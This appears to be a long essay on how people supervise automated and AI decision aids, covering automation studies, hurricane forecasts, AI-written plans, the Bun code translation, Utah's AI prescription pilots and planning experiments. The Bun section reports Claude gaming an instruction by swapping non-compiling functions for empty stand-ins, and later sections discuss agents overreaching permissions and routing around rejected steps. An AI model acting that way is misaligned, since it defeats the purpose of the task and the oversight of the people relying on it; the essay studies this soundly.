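Average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when a machine stops working. Onnasch and colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action, or more of the work at any one stage. They calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1.

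More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The second result is less consistent. Of the nine experiments that measured it, five found a decline, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement.

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the more automated system selected an action and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information, with figures of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown and both came from the same research group. The distinction between selecting an action and supplying or analysing information is close to the one between prostheses and instruments, but not identical.

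The routine results count against the fourth premise of the argument for instruments, which is that instruments help in unforeseen situations without making routine performance unacceptably worse. The results suggest that routine performance is usually worse with instruments, although technologists in the blood-bank pilot study made fewer errors with the less automated version. They don't show how much worse, because the scale records only the order of the results. An experiment in which automation raised accuracy from 95 to 96 percent could get the same score as one in which it raised accuracy from 60 to 96 percent. To decide whether the loss is acceptable, a designer would need the actual figures for the task, how often the machine fails, and how much harm each failure does.

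Also, an operator who has to take over after a breakdown usually knows that the machine has stopped, whereas a solution filter first has to notice that the machine's answer is wrong. Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning considered Onnasch and colleagues' choice of experiments reasonable but doubted that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems.

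### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting allows experts and machines to be compared in real work, because both predict the same storms and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Every six hours, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast of a storm's track and strength for the next five days. They draw on many computer models, including, since 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind trained on large amounts of past data. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the AI model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

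The Center's own *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025 the official track forecasts beat most models. But DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts for Atlantic storms up to three days ahead, and it also beat them for eastern Pacific storms two to five days ahead.

By 2026 the model had a clearer lead over the official forecasts. Through September 6, its track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

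Judged by track error, experts who had the model did worse than the model alone, though they could have matched it by copying it. In 2025 they could not have known which of their models would be best, so it would be unfair to blame them for not copying this one. They had less excuse in 2026, after the model had done so well the year before.

Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth. Suppose a model's four successive forecasts put a storm's landfall at 0, 80, 10 and 90 kilometres east of a city, and the last one is correct. The model's average error is 45 kilometres. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then moves halfway toward each new prediction will forecast 0, 40, 25 and 57.5 kilometres. The average error rises to 59 kilometres, but the forecast moves a total of 88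 kilometres instead of 230.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows why accuracy and usefulness can differ. DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its forecasts jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. But consistency alone isn't a reason to keep a person in charge, because a program could apply the same halfway rule.

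A better reason is that forecasters may have information the model lacks. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, explains that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm doesn't do. They also decide which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts were better than the models at predicting which storms would strengthen rapidly, one of the hardest parts of the job. But DeepMind's model was not available for most of that period, so forecasters may not have the same advantage over it.

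Blending predictions can also make a forecast worse. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana in October 2026, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, so averaging the two predictions would have been less accurate than using DeepMind's alone. This is only one storm, but the results for the whole season suggest that forecasters should give DeepMind's track predictions more weight than they did.

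### Letting the machine decide

The evidence on filtering supports letting a machine decide when it consistently beats the experts who use it, since even a skilled person can make a very accurate machine's results worse. In the 2024 meta-analysis, where the AI was stronger than the person, the two together did much worse than the AI alone. An organisation that has a person approve each decision because this seems safer may be getting worse decisions.

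This is a good objection to using instruments for every task, but it applies equally to the prosthesis. If the person's judgement makes the results worse, the organisation should stop asking for it in each case, rather than keep the person as a nominal filter caught in the double bind between responsibility and authority. In dangerous environments, where Woods accepted automation, removing the person can be worthwhile even if the machine is no better at the job.

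Automation still needs someone who is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to change the system. Suppose a factory lets a program order motor repairs without approval. A maintenance manager could take responsibility for using the program, compare its diagnoses with what mechanics find, and switch it off if its record gets worse. Judging the program's record is easier than judging single diagnoses. If its error rate rose from 2 to 8 percent, wrong repairs among 200 motors would rise from about 4 to about 16. The manager would notice that, even if no one could have spotted the errors in advance.

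The manager also needs a plan for breakdowns, such as stopping the conveyor or keeping a technician in practice. The machine should be better by a measure that includes rare but serious failures. A hurricane model with the lowest average track error might still be a poor choice for issuing warnings on its own if it failed to predict the sudden strengthening of storms near a coast.

An organisation can also automate some cases and leave others to people. Suppose 80 of 100 faulty motors have ordinary faults, which the program diagnoses correctly 95 percent of the time and a technician 85 percent. The other 20 have unusual faults, which the program gets right 50 percent of the time and the technician 70 percent. The program alone would get 76 + 10 = 86 right, and the technician alone 68 + 14 = 82. If the program took the ordinary faults and the technician the unusual ones, together they would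 get 76 + 14 = 90 right.

But the factory has to divide the motors between the program and the technician before anyone knows what is wrong with them. If it divided them at random, it would get only about 84 right, fewer than with the program alone. Shi and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to divide cases by how confident the person and the machine are. The division is easier when the factory knows something useful beforehand, such as whether anyone has modified the motor since the developers wrote the program's rules.

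## What the distinction says about AI assistants that deliver finished plans

Most of the machines that researchers have compared with people gave short answers, such as a diagnosis, a rating or a route. An AI assistant can deliver a finished plan, meaning a complete course of action or piece of work for the person to approve. Woods's 1985 description, in which the user gathers data for the machine and filters its solutions, still fits much of this arrangement, but the amount of work in each role has changed.

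### The 1985 roles today

| Role | Expert system | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | The program's specialty largely fixes it | The person describes it in ordinary language |
| Gathering data | The person, as the program directs | Mostly the assistant |
| Proposing a solution | The program | The assistant |
| Filtering the solution | The person judges one answer or a short list | The person judges a long plan or a day's work |
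| Carrying it out | The person | The person or the assistant |
| Answering for the outcome | The person | Usually the person or their organisation |

An assistant with access to an organisation's files can read contracts, search calendars and run calculations without anyone typing in the facts. The data gatherer only has to state the goal and supply context that the assistant can't find. This is less tedious than answering MYCIN's questions, but it is harder in one way. Those questions showed physicians which facts the program would use. Without them, the person writing a request has to decide what is worth mentioning, and people seldom mention what they take for granted, such as the speed of a conveyor.

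Many assistants also carry out their own plans. Someone who follows a recommendation by hand gets a second chance to notice a mistake. A technician who takes off the old bearing, for instance, may see that it is in good condition. If the assistant edits the records or places the order itself, the person loses that chance unless the designers make the assistant stop at certain points.

The solution filter has much more to judge. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, and each is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 45 percent of such plans (0.98⁴⁰) contain no mistake. Suppose also that a reviewer is as good as the experienced technician, who caught 60 percent of wrong answers and rejected 10 percent of right ones, and that the assistant repairs every mistake the reviewer catches. About 73 percent of the approved plans (0.992⁴⁰) will then be free of mistakes. But the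 reviewer will object to about four sound steps in every plan and to an unsound one in roughly every second plan. Because most of these objections are mistaken, the reviewer may well start to read less closely.

The person can also talk to the assistant, which matters more for the distinction than any of this. MYCIN could only list its rules, but an assistant will attempt every question Woods expected a good adviser to answer. Vicente thought the key to designing an instrument was to let users keep the ability to use and direct the computer's resources. Conversation gives them that ability, though they can also just approve what the assistant delivers.

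### A clinic changes its software

Suppose a clinic manager has to replace the clinic's patient-record software and asks an AI assistant to plan the move. The manager gives it access to the contracts, the calendar and the old program. Ten minutes later, the assistant delivers a 40-step plan. Staff will train in the first week of March, the records will move over the following weekend, and the old licence will end before it renews. The assistant has confirmed that all 12,000 records will transfer. The manager checks the dates and the price, moves a training session that clashes with a holiday, and approves the plan.

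Every step in the plan is sound, but the plan has no step for transferring the notes field, so all 12,000 records will arrive without their notes. The nurses use that field to record the next test date for each patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. Without those dates, some patients may miss a test and go on taking a dangerous dose. A reviewer who checks the plan one step at a time is unlikely to notice the omission, because none of the steps is wrong.

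The manager could instead use the same assistant to investigate the move before asking for a plan. They might start by asking, "What will staff be unable to do on the first Monday?" The assistant compares the two programs and reports that the notes won't transfer and that 212 of them contain dates. The manager doesn't know what the dates are for, so they ask a nurse who does.

The manager then asks how many appointments the clinic would lose while staff learn the new software. The clinic sees 120 patients a day in March. If staff work at 70 percent of their normal speed for the first week, they can see only 84, so the clinic has to postpone 36 appointments a day, or 180 over five days. The manager asks for the same calculation for a quiet week in April, when the clinic has only 90 bookings a day. It would postpone 6 a day, or 30 in all. Waiting until April means paying for the old software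 for three more weeks at $2,000 a week. The clinic would spend $6,000 to avoid postponing 150 appointments, or $40 per appointment.

The manager thinks that is worth it. Another manager might not, but the assistant had settled the question in its finished plan without raising it. It had found the cheapest date because nobody had mentioned any other goal. Woods warned designers about this kind of failure, solving the wrong problem, which he called an error of the third kind.

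The manager asks what the clinic would need to go back to the old software if the new one failed, then decides on the April week and has the assistant write the detailed schedule. The assistant is a prosthesis for the scheduling, but it is an instrument for the move as a whole because the manager has worked out what the schedule has to achieve.

This takes an afternoon instead of ten minutes, and it depends on the manager asking good questions. A manager who never asked about the first Monday would have missed the test dates too. A more capable assistant might have noticed the notes and added a step for them unprompted, so finished plans should have fewer such gaps as assistants improve. The choice between March and April is different, because no file records how much the clinic would pay to avoid postponing an appointment, so the assistant would have to ask. It would then be choosing the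 question, as an expert system does, but the manager could answer in any form, ask for more figures or change the subject. A good question from a machine can therefore help someone who is still solving the problem.

The manager could also ask for a finished plan and question it afterwards. This is faster, but the studies of flight planning suggest that an early recommendation can change how people see the whole situation, so the manager should write down their own concerns before opening the plan. Woods thought that people should treat a machine's output as evidence, like a witness's testimony, and not as a solution to accept or reject. The first plan is then good evidence that a move in March is possible and cheap, but poor evidence that March is the best time.

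### Proofs, code and hypotheses

Work that is easier to check needs less filtering. A mathematical proof needs very little if its author writes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step by fixed rules, so no mathematician has to judge the steps, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

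A reliable check also makes an unreliable machine useful. Suppose a machine finds a correct proof on only 5 percent of its attempts. If a checker accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one, the machine can keep trying, and after 60 attempts it has a 95 percent chance of success. Now suppose the machine writes plans instead, 5 percent of them are good, and a human reviewer accepts every good plan but also 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the reviewer accepts 50 good ones and 95 bad ones. About two-thirds of the accepted plans are bad, and more attempts don't change that proportion.

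Code falls between proofs and plans, because tests can check much of what it does. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that the AI Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

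The translation added about a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read them, so Sumner could not have filtered them individually. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide.
2. Claude translated 3 of the 1,448 files as a trial.
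3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, at least two other copies saw only the changes and had instructions to find reasons why they wouldn't work.
4. The copies corrected the new program until it passed all of the old program's tests, which made more than a million separate checks.
5. Sumner ran some further checks by hand and merged the new code.

Throughout, Sumner watched the output for signs of trouble and responded to them by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At one point, Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the goal as Sumner had worded it but defeated its purpose. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification,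 and the problem stopped within hours.

Claude was a prosthesis for writing the individual lines and an instrument for the project as a whole. Sumner decided how to approach the translation, tried the method on a small scale and changed it when it went wrong. Sumner could do this partly because the old program defined what the new one should do. A team building something new has no such standard and must base its tests on the same incomplete idea of the goal that it gives the assistant.

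Even here, the checks missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction inside a safety check ran in every version of the old program, but the Rust compiler dropped it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in developers' builds and broke for some users. A person comparing the two texts could easily approve that line. The new program nevertheless went into everyday use before its official release. Willison (2026) found its version number inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

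Scientists often cannot quickly test a machine's suggestions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a month might gain more from an instrument that shows which experiment would rule out the most hypotheses than from another 500 hypotheses, which would add little.

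### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 is gradually removing the solution filter. It lets an AI made by Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne, and is the first such pilot in the state, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI can choose only from topical treatments that the company has approved in advance. The patient gathers the data and a physician who hasn't met the patient filters the solution, whereas the 1985 user did both.

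ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, together with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed on to a clinician.

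ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These requirements are modest. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 percent. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent. Agreement also doesn't show that a prescription is correct. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept a prescription they would not have written, as the radiologists did with wrong ratings. The company could measure this by having physicians prescribe for some patients before seeing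 the AI's choice.

A reviewer who sees a 10 percent sample can't protect individual patients. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1 percent of them are wrong. The sample will contain one of the 10 wrong prescriptions on average, and about a third of the time it will contain none. But if the error rate rose to 5 percent, the sample would contain about five wrong prescriptions on average and would miss all 50 only about half a percent of the time. By the third stage the physician audits the AI's record, like the maintenance manager who oversaw automatic motor repairs.

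An auditor avoids the double bind between responsibility and authority only if someone else is responsible for each case. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and other parties, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of use to exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. This arrangement is more honest than still requiring a physician to sign prescriptions that nobody has time to examine.

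Critics had already objected to this way of reducing review. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned Utah's AI office about pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10 percent of later ones, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend that pilot immediately, partly because patients who renew without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

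The board's objection applies to which question the AI answers, as well as to whether the answer is right. An AI may correctly conclude that nothing forbids a renewal when the patient needs to know whether this is still the right drug. A visit to a physician gives someone a chance to raise that question. This is less of a risk in the acne pilot because patients can see whether their skin improves. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working. Members of the licensing board also helped develop this pilot. It is a fairly good case for a prosthesis because the choice of treatments is narrow and feedback is quick.

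### Tool AI

Researchers concerned about very powerful AI have also asked whether it is safer to build machines that only advise. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which criticised an organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the organisation had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and other good options, and leaves the person to act. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

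Karnofsky's "tool" can choose an action but does not carry it out, so it can still be a prosthesis. MYCIN would count as a tool because the physician gave the drugs. So would the system that produced the clinic's 40-step plan, as long as the manager carried it out. However, Karnofsky's tool does more than recommend. If it shows the consequences and the alternatives and lets the user explore them, it comes close to an instrument.

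The protection a tool offers depends on how well its user can judge what it displays. A driver knows what makes a good route and can see most of it on a map. A plan to reorganise a hospital might have thousands of consequences, and the machine has to select the few that will fit in a summary. If it leaves out the warfarin test dates, the summary will still look complete. The user then controls the action but depends on the machine to select what is important.

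Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) objected on economic grounds that people would prefer agents, partly because an agent doesn't have to wait for someone to approve each action. The Bun project supports this. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, and having a person approve each change would have removed most of the advantage. Claude took thousands of small, reversible actions without waiting for approval, but Sumner still decided when to start, when to change the method and whether to commit the project to the new code by merging it.

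### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, proposed in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that people could use very capable AI without handing a whole problem to a single agent. Some systems would propose plans, separate ones would evaluate them, and people would choose among them. Other systems would carry out the chosen plan as a series of limited tasks, while people and machines monitored the results. Drexler compared this to the way human organisations divide up their work.

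Having a separate system evaluate an assistant's plan has a clear advantage, because that system can have the job of finding what is wrong with the plan, whereas the assistant's own explanation may only make it more convincing. Sumner used the same principle by having copies of Claude review code without seeing any of the reasoning of the copies that wrote it.

But adding evaluators helps only with flaws that at least one of them can detect. Suppose 5 percent of the serious flaws in plans involve facts that no evaluator has, such as why the nurses type dates into a notes field, and each evaluator independently catches 80 percent of the rest. One evaluator would miss 5 + 19 = 24 percent of serious flaws, three would miss about 6 percent, and ten would still miss about 5 percent. If the evaluators come from the same AI model, their mistakes won't be independent, so three would miss more than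 6 percent. The person who chooses is most useful for finding the flaws that remain, but can find them only by knowing something the evaluators don't.

Suppose the clinic's manager receives three plans for the software move, with overall scores of 87, 81 and 74. The manager didn't choose what the scores measure and can't tell why one plan did better. The plan that scored 87 would be the obvious choice, and the manager would have to justify any other. This manager is a solution filter, however many systems took part, and the scores have made it harder to reject the top plan.

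The evaluations work as instruments if the manager can use them to solve the problem. An evaluator could report that one plan would postpone 180 appointments and another would postpone 30 but cost $6,000 more. The clinic can later compare these predictions with what happens and decide how far to trust that evaluator next time. The manager can weigh the appointments against the money, ask what would happen if training took twice as long, or add a requirement that every plan protect patients' blood tests. They can also add a plan of their own, as with the ranked delivery plans. The evaluators then act as critics and simulations, and the manager is what Woods called a manager of knowledge resources.

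This manager needs time and must understand the clinic well enough to recognise a bad prediction. Carrying out the plan in small steps helps with both. The clinic could move one physician's patients first, just as Sumner tried the translation on three files, and have the nurses use the new software for a week while the old one is still running. A nurse would probably notice within days that the test dates were missing.

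## Experiments with AI assistants that propose plans or support planning

The clinic's manager got a better plan by investigating the move first, but the example is invented, so the manager could ask all the right questions. Experiments show what real people do when an assistant gives them a plan and a chance to improve it.

### Editing a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants worked with an assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into one action in a simulation. Its plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could check and correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and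 some neither.

The table shows how often three of the tasks ended correctly, along with the average for all six.

| Task | What went wrong without help | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | The plan put two exchanges in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms | Very little | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | The assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
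| Average of all six | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The plan for exchanging currency was plausible but wrong. It put both exchanges the user wanted into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial. Those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step, but only about one in nine of them got a correct result. Of those who couldn't edit the plan, more than four in five trusted it.

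Editing also made good plans worse. The three sound plans each started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Letting people edit a plan therefore involves the same trade-off as letting them reject a machine's answers, and it would probably help less with a newer model that wrote fewer flawed plans.

Editing also did not help people judge which plans to trust. He and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if the person trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted any other plan. About half of the judgements were correct, whether or not people could edit. This measure is somewhat harsh. For example, the plan for paying a credit card bill scored only 3, but the assistant working alone carried it out correctly 78 percent of the time, so trusting it was reasonable.

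Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An itinerary is easier to compare with a request than an abstract step, but more than three-quarters of the people who could check it still got a wrong result.

People who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Those who could intervene at both stages took about ten minutes longer in a session meant to last 30 minutes. Their success rate was 2 points higher than that of people who left everything to the assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

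This assistant was only nominally an instrument. Participants could change any step, but the assistant had already divided up the task, and they couldn't revise the plan after seeing the results of the first actions. One participant wanted to plan, test, observe and then plan again, which is closer to how Sumner supervised the translation of Bun.

### How carefully people approve

Of the 121 people who could edit plans in this experiment, 17 never changed one. They may have read the plans and found nothing wrong, or may not have read them. Data from Claude Code suggest that people examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the program's requests to take an action but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how carefully users read, because most of the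 actions are routine and someone may reject a sound plan after thinking of something else they want.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured careless approval more directly. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but low stakes don't easily explain why they did worse later in a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

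Asking people for approval less often may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw when every action needed approval, and 67 percent when their own standing rules determined which actions they saw.

An agent's requests for permission can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports the paper examines, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

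Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time they had and the harm an action could do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that programs distinguish between a person rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, a person who thinks the plan is wrong may have to reject its steps one by one, while the agent looks for another way to do the same thing.

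### Forward and backward support

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of decision support with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In backward support, the machine recommends a decision and the person works back to the facts to see whether they justify it. In forward support, the machine helps the person reason from the facts toward a decision. The flight-planning experiments of the 1990s had mostly compared different amounts of automation instead.

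The pilots had to choose where to land when they could not continue to their destination. Eight pilots used each version of a program that displayed nearby airports on a map and in a table:

- The plain version gave the weather, runway conditions and remaining fuel for each airport, with no advice.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and recommended up to three.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. In an emergency it adjusted the highlights but recommended nothing.
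- The combined version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The rankings came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not from a language model.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The program recommended Hanover, which was nearby and had good ground connections. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the program did not consider traffic. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the other diverted flights.

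| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations did significantly worse than pilots with the plain version (one-sided p = 0.02). Chance could easily explain the difference between forward and backward support, which was six pilots against four (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.61). The pilots' reasoning offers some further evidence, since only two pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

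The continuous version recommended nothing, but it also steered some pilots toward Hanover by marking Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots considered the wetness harmless but found the red hard to ignore, while pilots with the plain version barely mentioned the wetness. A designer's choice of what to highlight can therefore influence a decision almost as a recommendation would.

Forward support did not make decisions take longer, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain version. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this result is only suggestive (p = 0.073). Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca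 in case they had to land quickly, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots who had not prepared had to check it first.

The researchers timed only the decision, not the preparation before it. This is the right measure in an aircraft, because pilots have time to spare in normal flight and very little in an emergency. But someone who prepared a budget with continuous support might save no time overall.

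Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. But 30 said that the program's greatest value was a quick overview of information that they normally have to collect from several places. The plain version, which already provided this overview, was an instrument, and its users did best on the Hamburg flight.

### Evidence without a recommendation

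In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argues that decision aids should stop recommending an answer and then defending it. He proposes a more general form of forward support called evaluative AI. An evaluative aid may point out a few likely options, but the person chooses which to examine and receives the evidence for and against each. For example, a physician who suspects pneumonia might learn that the patient's fever supports this and a clear X-ray counts against it, then ask for the same evidence about influenza. A critic would instead wait until the physician had proposed a diagnosis.

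Evaluative AI is designed as an instrument, since the person keeps control of what to consider. Miller intends it mainly for important, infrequent decisions, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. To measure the evidence, the researchers used a weight for each feature:

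weight = log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | other hypotheses) ]

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses are very well built, but only 15 percent of other houses are. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.4. Because the weight is positive, good construction supports the hypothesis that the price is high. If good construction were less common in high-priced houses than in others, its weight would be negative and it would count against a high price.

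The researchers compared three displays. They also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
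| The same evidence without the prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The third display, evaluative AI, led to the best Brier score. However, Le and colleagues had chosen the 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with the first display, evaluative AI led people away from the model's answer about 21 percentage points more often when that answer was wrong, and about 7 points more often when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had found the right one, the recommendation would have led to more right answers than evaluative AI if the model had been right more than about 76 percent of the time. This assumes that people would respond to a better model in the same way.

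Evidence can mislead people too. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price and the participants all chose medium, but the price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. 375 people estimated the probability that each of four others earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Participants with evaluative AI could press one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only the model's recommendation. Always answering "50 percent" would have scored 0.25. The experiment gives no sign that evaluative AI helped, but the differences among all five groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so it doesn't show harm either.

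The model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, or 75 percent, which is close to the accuracy at which the advantage in the house-price experiment would have disappeared. Another possible reason is that people made limited use of the evidence. Only 63 percent of those with evaluative AI opened both kinds every time. When explaining their decisions, people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6 of the characteristics on average, while people without AI mentioned 3.1. Some of them may have written about the AI instead. But if they considered fewer facts, the aid was not really an instrument, because it replaced some of the reasoning it was meant to support.

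Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that average accuracy might hide. They had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions of this help. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted that the theme was present, and explanations made this effect larger. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Knowledge of the task made people better at detecting themes but did not prevent recommendations from lowering their threshold.

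Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It isn't necessarily harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them a little closer to neutral. The same shift would be more worrying in their example of a forensic analyst, where accepting a match on weaker evidence could mean accusing an innocent person.

### The price of using evidence

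People in Benk and Miller's experiment took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. In Kornowicz's experiment, the averages were about 52 and 41 seconds. Le and colleagues found no difference; both groups took about 18 minutes for the whole task.

These results are easier to reconcile if much of the extra time goes into reading the evidence. Le and colleagues presented their recommendation with evidence, so both groups had something to read. In Kornowicz's study, a group that saw a recommendation with the evidence took 57 seconds, slightly longer than the group with evaluative AI. An organisation that wants people to study the reasons for a recommendation should therefore expect to lose much of the time the recommendation saves.

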